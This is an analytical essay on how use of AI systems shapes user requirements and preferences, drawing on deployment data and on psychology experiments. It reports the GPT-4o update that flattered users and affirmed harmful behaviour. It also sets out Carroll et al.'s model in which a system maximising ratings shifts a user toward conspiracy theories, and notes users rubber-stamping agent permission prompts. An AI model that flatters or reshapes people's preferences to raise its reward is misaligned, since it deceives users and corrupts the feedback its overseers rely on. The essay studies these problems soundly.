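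In a more direct test, researchers could show some managers one polished acknowledgement and others three rough ones, and record every requirement they mention. All the managers would then use the assistant for a month while the researchers count any new requirements. If the managers who saw three drafts raised fewer new requirements, the extra drafts would have helped them notice requirements earlier. If the managers who saw one draft mostly ended up wanting messages like it, while the others wanted something else, the first draft had probably set their idea of a good message.

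## Records of deployed AI systems: how use changes what people ask for

Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and many others have used Anthropic's Claude. Both companies have published analyses of users' requests. These requests have clearly changed over time, but it is harder to tell whether the same people came to want different things.

### Changed users or different users

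The mix of requests can change even if each user keeps asking for the same things. Suppose half of long-standing users' messages are about work, but only a fifth of newcomers' are. The share of messages about work then falls as newcomers join.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, all from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. They grouped users by sign-up date and found that the rise came mainly from existing users changing what they asked for. Messages about work still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold.

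Messages per active user also rose in every sign-up group. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to better models and to users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". The second explanation describes emergent requirements, but the totals can't show how much of the growth it accounts for. The average also excludes people who stopped using ChatGPT, so it can rise even if nobody who stayed sent more messages.

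A new capability can have a lasting effect on what people ask for. Requests involving images and other media grew from 2% of messages to just over 7%, with a jump in April 2025 when ChatGPT gained a new image generator. The share later fell from its April peak but stayed well above its old level.

Some of the apparent change may come from people moving their work to accounts or tools outside the sample. The sample leaves out business accounts, so if a firm buys accounts for its staff, their work messages disappear from the data while their personal ones remain. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, possibly because programmers had switched to other tools.

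Anthropic (2026) studied learning curves using a million conversations from one week in February 2026. Personal use of Claude had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations since November, partly because more casual users had joined. But personal conversations made up only 38% of use among people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44% among the newest users. People with at least six months' experience were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points when comparing people doing the same task. Anthropic thinks experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, but warns that early adopters may have differed from the start and that people who found Claude useless have left.

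That warning applies to the ChatGPT records, where people who had signed up earlier also sent a larger share of their messages about work. Anyone who looked at a single week might have concluded that experience leads people towards work, even though the share of work messages was falling in every group.

### How much freedom people give a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops.)

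Anthropic says that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. If so, they no longer need the agent to ask before acting, but they need to see what it is doing and be able to stop it.

These figures mix changes in users over time with differences between users. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such people may have trusted agents from the start. Anthropic could check this by looking at the same people's behavior in their first 50 sessions.

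Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 5%, the user was changing the requirements mid-task, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. The 5% probably understates how often people discover requirements, because many would wait for the finished work before asking for something else, and some "corrections" may be requirements that the user recognised only after seeing the code.

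Anthropic later made "auto mode", which lets Claude work for longer without stopping for approval, the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a log showed users had approved 97% of permission requests, which suggested that approving had become a habit and that the safeguard was not working as intended. But the high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Now that auto mode is the default, a high rate of automatic approval no longer shows that users chose it.

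### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

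Tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users, AI experts and former executives all warned about an OpenAI model's flattery, according to VentureBeat (2025). They wanted a model that didn't flatter, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, already had a whole section on this. OpenAI's release checks, however, didn't include a test for it.

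The ratings had missed the problem because they measured whether people liked a reply. Someone can enjoy each compliment without wanting an adviser who always agrees. OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Bing's executives had a similar problem when a fault increased the number of searches.

Use revealed how much it mattered that ChatGPT not flatter people. OpenAI says people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year before. Flattery does little harm when the subject is a poem, but it can do more when the subject is someone's health. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

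### The model people wanted back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that the "level of attachment" was surprising. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work was a mistake.

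In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the hashtag #keep4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said people's work depended on it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found emotional attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones, but it covered only 150 posts in all.

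Users wanted more than to get GPT-4o back. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 12% wanted fairer arrangements for replacing models, such as proper notice. The checks on this classification are still incomplete.

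Nobody could have asked to keep GPT-4o before using it, so that requirement was use-created. The wish for a patient listener is much older and was at most unstated. People could also have asked for notice earlier, since anyone who depends on a tool for work would probably ask for it if the subject came up. Many of the MIT staff Mackay interviewed had also wanted an upgraded system to work as it had before.

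Usage figures gave little warning of how attached users could become to the model. Only 1.9% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled were about relationships and personal reflection, though at June 2025 volume that is about 50 million messages a day. A message's topic also doesn't show how the user feels about the model, because someone can grow attached to it while discussing recipes.

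OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had better personalities and controls for warmth. But 0.1% is a poor measure of how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

Some users told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.2 still wasn't the same, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged such relationships. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes the common complaint that the later models had lost their empathy. If the paper is right, people had lost something they valued but were wrong about what it was, and making the new models more empathetic wouldn't have restored it.

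User demands in the two cases also conflicted. In April, users complained that GPT-4o was too agreeable, and in August, others missed its warmth. OpenAI considered less emotional reliance an improvement in GPT-5, but some of its customers saw it as a loss. User demand is evidence of a requirement, but the company still has to decide whether meeting it would be good for users.

### Agents that act through people's accounts

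OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 to compete with Meta's Muse. Dots can carry out tasks as well as talk. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, gives examples such as noticing a higher internet bill, searching for apartments, and starting a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

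These are the company's suggestions, and there seems to be no public data yet on what people delegate first, what they add later or which limits they impose after an error. In early press coverage, the headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* calls the things a Dot does unasked its best feature, and nobody can list those in advance. But Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends setting rules before letting it act, which assumes that people can state some of their limits beforehand.

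OpenAI or Meta could find out how use changes what people ask for by recording each user's permissions every week. Suppose the manager in the email example lets the assistant sort messages in January, draft replies in March and send them in May. In June it sends a client the wrong price, and the manager forbids it to send any message that mentions money. That limit was an unstated requirement if most managers would have named it when asked in January, and one recognised from an example if they name it only after reading about someone else's error.

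### How an agent changes what its principal wants

Agents make new tasks easy, so people attempt things they wouldn't have done by hand. The growth in image requests is good evidence that this pattern, known as the task–artifact cycle, happens with AI, but it doesn't show whether people had wanted pictures all along.

An agent can also show users options they hadn't considered. In a sample of 500,000 turns, the most common reason Claude Code stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In Szymanski and colleagues' study, sample answers changed the dietitians' criteria within half an hour, but the study doesn't show whether such changes last.

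People then come to rely on the agent. The protests over GPT-4o show this clearly for some users, and Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list controlled chatbot studies lasting three to twelve weeks, including one on psychological dependence. They warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and they call for data covering much longer periods.

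Finally, an agent may take over the work through which people learn what they want. If an assistant had always handled the small client's messages, the manager might never have formed the rule about answering them the same day. All of this can happen even if the agent has no incentive to change people's preferences.

This last step has the least evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who navigate by GPS can become worse at navigating without it. Anthropic projects that travel agents would be left with more routine work if AI took over their complex planning. Both concern skills rather than preferences. A better test would be to give new managers an assistant either immediately or after three months of sorting their own mail, then ask both groups which messages matter and why. If the second group could give many more rules, sorting their own mail had taught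 them something they would not have learned by delegating it.

### The case for gradual release

If some requirements appear only through use, a company has to release a system to learn them, but it can limit the damage by releasing it to a few people first. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and understand what matters most to users. It also writes in its release notes that benchmarks don't always reveal problems with tone and conversational flow.

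Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A one-week test on 10,000 people would probably miss this, because the expected number of cases is 0.1. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a release to 1% of them would produce about 50 cases a week, compared with 5,000 if everyone had the update. OpenAI instead completed the rollout to all users in about a day, and needed two more days to see that something was wrong.

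A slower release helps only if somebody is looking for the right problem. OpenAI had already tried the April update on a small group, whose reactions encouraged the company to release it. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' doubts and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Some volunteers may not report flattery because they enjoy it.

The main objection to learning from use is that some failures do too much harm. Even if a failure harms only fifty people, they didn't agree to take that risk so that others could have a better product. OpenAI accepts this objection for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and tests for them before release. In September 2026 it delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Boehm's advice on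 safety-critical hardware rests on the same reasoning.

Discovering requirements through use is riskier when an agent's actions can't be undone. Anthropic had Claude judge which of 998,481 sampled actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Only about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared to be. A company can require approval for those and let people discover through use how they want everything else done. However, approval protects people only if they read the requests, and users of Claude Code had approved 97% of the requests they saw.

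Gradual release also assumes that the company can withdraw a system. OpenAI reversed the April update in about a day because people had hardly begun to use it. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it, and by then removing it did harm. A longer trial reveals more of the requirements that form slowly, but it also gives people more time to come to depend on a system the company may later withdraw.

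## Psychological experiments on whether use reveals preferences or creates them

The records of ChatGPT and Claude use can show what people asked for, but not whether they had those preferences before they used an AI system. Psychologists and economists have argued about the general question since the early 1970s and have tested it mostly with bets, prices and photographs.

### Discovered and constructed preferences

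The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have stable preferences but may not know them well. They choose inconsistently when a task is new, and become more consistent with practice, feedback and a real stake in the result, because they find out what they want. The email manager's dislike of the cheery acknowledgement would be a latent preference, one that existed before the manager read the message.

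According to the constructed preference view, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic helped develop, people often have no preference until they have to choose, and how the choice is presented affects the preference they form. On this view, the manager might have settled on a different tone if the first acknowledgement had been stiff instead of cheery.

According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them, and that these preferences become more stable with experience. Someone buying a first pushchair may not know whether extra weight is good because it adds stability or bad because it makes steering harder, while a parent who has owned a heavy one knows.

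A requirement created by use can come from a preference the user already had. The manager who asked for drafted replies, for example, may have long wanted to get through the mail quickly. The experiments below test whether the preference itself changes, which is harder to establish.

### Bets that people choose but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

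- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average, the two pay almost the same:

safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a single value for each bet should put the higher price on the one they chose. But 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Choosing the long shot and then putting a higher price on the safer bet was rare, and 83% never did it, so carelessness alone can't explain the pattern. The students had also felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about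 the others.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more. One participant explained that the value of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

The students in that experiment only imagined the bets. In another, 14 men played for real money and gave every choice and price three times before the final one counted. Six always made the predicted reversal and five sometimes did. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of the men and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after learning how their answers could cost them money, and two refused to change.

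Suppose a man prices a long shot at $8 and a safer bet at $4, but would rather play the safer bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $8, lets him swap it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet back for $4. The man has lost $4 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the process.

The nine men who changed their answers may have discovered what they really preferred, as a supporter of Plott could argue, or they may have formed a consistent preference to satisfy an experimenter who had become more and more insistent. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas. Experience of gambling evidently doesn't remove the reversals, though gamblers rarely have to put a selling price on a bet.

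Results like these haven't persuaded economists to abandon the theory of rational choice. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the theory, but says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

A bigger challenge came in 2003 from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy one. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

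Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The arbitrary number had changed how much they would pay but not how they ranked the products. Ariely and colleagues conclude that a first answer can be largely arbitrary, and that people then keep their later answers consistent with it. If so, even a customer whose choices have looked orderly for years may have made the first one arbitrarily.

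The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. They had 132 people listen to it and then asked how much each would need to be paid to hear more. People first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents. The gap didn't shrink over nine rounds.

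Other researchers have found much weaker effects for ordinary goods. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports an experiment in which a computer gave each of 79 students a random number. The correlation between that number and the students' selling prices ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. The correlation with buying prices was close to zero, and the researchers found no effect for lotteries.

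Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to produce the anchor number, so that everyone could see it was arbitrary. People whose numbers were in the top fifth priced a bottle of wine only 7% higher than those in the bottom fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that people may resist an arbitrary number better when they know the product.

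The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they couldn't reproduce the 2003 result, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the replication data were entirely consistent with it.

*50 Years of Anchoring* pools 2,603 results and finds that arbitrary numbers have a large effect overall. People shown high numbers and people shown low ones give answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart. But much of this research asks people to estimate facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, also reports that the effect is smaller or absent when the number is random or people have money at stake.

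The threefold differences found in 2003 are therefore probably not typical of familiar goods. A new kind of software may resemble the noise more than the wine, since few people know what an hour of an AI agent's help is worth to them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that some people had no established sense of whether an experience was good or bad even after trying it.

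### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

An experiment suggests that users' answers may be unreliable when they are asked whether they always wanted something. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

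People immediately noticed only 13% of 354 swaps. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raises this to 26% at most. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps immediately.

Most people explained the choice they hadn't made, and raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people praised features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. A few described the face they had originally picked.

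Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. People may have had a preference when they pointed at a photograph and then lost track of it, so the finding doesn't prove that they had none. It does mean that a manager could sincerely say "I always wanted drafted replies" when the idea came from the assistant. This is another reason to record what people want before they use a system.

### What practice changes

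Hoeffler and Ariely tested what kind of experience makes preferences settle. They divided 84 students into four groups and used unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and how many points each earned towards the students' pay. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another also heard them. A third group chose between two sounds when one was obviously better, and a fourth faced real trade-offs, such as a louder sound for more points. Everyone then compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs.

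Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced trade-offs. Two further studies found that making a choice, and making it repeatedly, also made preferences more stable. For the email assistant, this suggests that having the manager choose between a short draft and a longer, friendlier one would help more than describing both.

Plott's hypothesis predicts this growing stability, but so does the view that preferences are constructed, because someone who starts from an arbitrary price and sticks to it also becomes stable. To support Plott, an experiment would have to show that practice brings people who started from different prices to the same price.

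Trading with other people can bring their prices closer together without removing the effect of an arbitrary starting number. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which small groups bid on how much they would be paid to hear the noise. The bids converged within each group, but groups that had started with a high number received an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents for groups that had started with a low one. In the wine experiment, where the random number had made no difference, trading also brought people's prices closer together within each group. They may have learned something about the wine from each other or simply copied each other.

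### A test using the order of previews

Researchers can test whether people who start differently end up with the same preferences by showing everyone the same software previews in different orders. Suppose the email assistant's developers have three sample acknowledgements, one plain, one warm and one formal. They randomly assign 200 managers to see either the plain or the warm sample first. Everyone sees all three, then chooses one and writes down what a good acknowledgement must do.

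If the managers have stable latent preferences, about the same share of each group should choose the plain version. If they construct their preferences along the way, the shares may differ. Suppose 70% choose the plain version when they see it first, but only 40% when they see the warm one first. Chance aside, at least 30% of the managers would have chosen differently if they had seen the samples in the other order.

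The result is uninformative if people can stop before seeing every sample. A manager with fixed tastes might rate the plain sample 9 out of 10, the warm one 7 and the formal one 4, and accept anything rated 7 or more. This manager would accept the warm sample if it came first, without ever seeing the plain one, but would accept the plain sample if that came first. The choice would depend on the order even though the preference never changed. Ordinary conversations with AI agents usually end as soon as the user is satisfied, so records of them can't replace this experiment.

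Order could also matter because people forget the first sample or don't care which one they get. The developers can guard against forgetting by showing all three side by side at the end, in random positions. They can check for indifference by asking whether the manager would still choose the same version if the assistant took a minute longer to write it. Repeating the choice after a month of use would show whether an order effect lasts.

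Even if both groups agree, the managers may not have had the preference beforehand, because seeing the same three samples could have led everyone to form it. A third group shown different samples would help check this. Criteria drift alone is consistent with use either revealing preferences or creating them, and simulated users like DiscoverLLM's can't show which is happening because their wishes are preset.

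Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, propose looking for this kind of path dependence but don't run the experiment. They write that interacting with an AI system can reveal an aim the person couldn't express, refine a vague one, or change the person's standard for success. They warn that no single sign proves the interaction changed the standard, since people also change their minds for ordinary reasons.

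Fourati and colleagues also argue that even a perfect predictor couldn't always skip the process. In their example, someone asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop and, after seeing many pictures, comes to want a cosy neighbourhood café. If an AI system had produced the café immediately, the person might have rejected it, because they hadn't yet made the comparisons that would make it appealing. Researchers could test this by showing some people the café at once. But Fourati and colleagues add that if the system persuades the person with a good explanation, the explanation has merely compressed the process. This makes it hard to think of a result that would count against their argument.

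The fifth experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* comes close to an order test. Forty-four students heard three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each one, they considered a suggested payment. Half of them met the suggestions in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the other half in the order 90, 50 and 10. These are the average payments they then asked for:

| Order of suggestions | First sound | Second sound | Third sound |
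|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 cents | 33.5 cents | 43.5 cents | 45.3 cents |
| 90, 50, 10 cents | 72.8 cents | 63.2 cents | 63.1 cents |

By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three suggested payments, so if preferences were stable, the groups should have asked for equal amounts. If the latest suggestion mattered most, the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more. It asked for less, so the first suggestion still had the strongest influence, although the gap between the groups had shrunk by more than half. This supports the view that use creates preferences, but the evidence comes from one small experiment on pricing sounds. The students never went back to compare all three sounds, and a suggested payment is very different from a working preview.

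### When satisfaction is the reward

Suppose a manager rates an assistant's drafts 6 out of 10 in January and 9 in June. If the manager's standard has stayed the same, or using the assistant has only made that standard clearer to the manager, the drafts have improved. But if the manager has got used to mediocre drafts, the higher rating is not evidence that they improved. A company that rewards its assistant for high ratings rewards it equally in both cases.

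Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the usual model of an AI system that learns from rewards, a fixed function scores each action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The new element, θ, is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change θ as well as the situation, so it can change how the person will score the system's later actions.

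In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first time counts as −100. But seeing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, the totals after three steps depend on which of Bob's preferences do the scoring:

| Preferences used for scoring | Show theories three times | Do nothing |
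|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore change Bob if it has at least three steps. Nobody has to give it the goal of changing anyone. More generally, if changing someone costs c once and then gains g at every later step, the total after n steps is

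total = −c + g × (n − 1)

which is positive once n is greater than 1 + c/g. If the person hates the change at first (c = 1,000) and the later gain is tiny (g = 1), the change still pays off after 1,001 steps. An email assistant could handle that many messages within weeks.

Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead would choose it every time, whereas one that plans further ahead could take the lost trust into account. Google's long-term tests of advertisements dealt with a similar loss.

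The scores alone don't determine whether the influence is bad. Suppose Bob hates running, and a coaching app gets him to run until he loves it. The scores could be the same, −100 at first and +100 afterwards, yet many people would be grateful for the app. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to decide which of Bob's preferences should count.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

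Judging the assistant by Alice's earlier preferences would hold her to the promise, but it would also prevent her from ever legitimately changing her mind, for example after her doctor says that she has recovered. It also doesn't guarantee a good result for her. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

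Judging by later preferences respects what people have learned and fits Plott's view well. But an assistant that can shape those preferences can make almost anything look good afterwards. In the table, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores highest by this standard. Carroll and colleagues note that training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this standard and may encourage flattery.

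A third answer is to use Alice's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully. This would let her correct a mistake without giving the assistant credit for misleading her. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how much thought is enough. If preferences are constructed, there may also be no single answer. Alice might reach one conclusion after reading about heart disease and then about the pleasure of eating with friends, and another after reading about them in the opposite order.

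The assistant could instead follow the preferences that Alice would have developed without it. In the email example, a colleague without the assistant provides this comparison. However, this standard does not count the changes that people want from a tutor or a therapist as benefits. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only behaviour that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this permits only inaction. They compare eight standards and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

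In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. People can't choose such an experience by imagining how much they would enjoy it, because they can't imagine it properly and, in a sense, a different person will be enjoying it. Paul suggests that they can choose it because they want to discover who they will become. That may help someone deciding whether to become a parent, but it gives little guidance to a company deciding how its product should change millions of users.

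Fourati and colleagues would judge an AI system's influence by its process instead of its outcome. They accept that the system will influence people who are still working out what they want, and call it manipulation when the system undermines their ability to notice the influence, question it or change direction. This test would allow a coaching app that openly tries to make Bob enjoy running, but not a feed that quietly turns him into a conspiracy theorist. However, people who fail to notice that they are holding the wrong photograph may also fail to notice that their standards have changed. An assistant could help them notice by keeping a dated copy of their original request and showing it to them before acting on a very different one.
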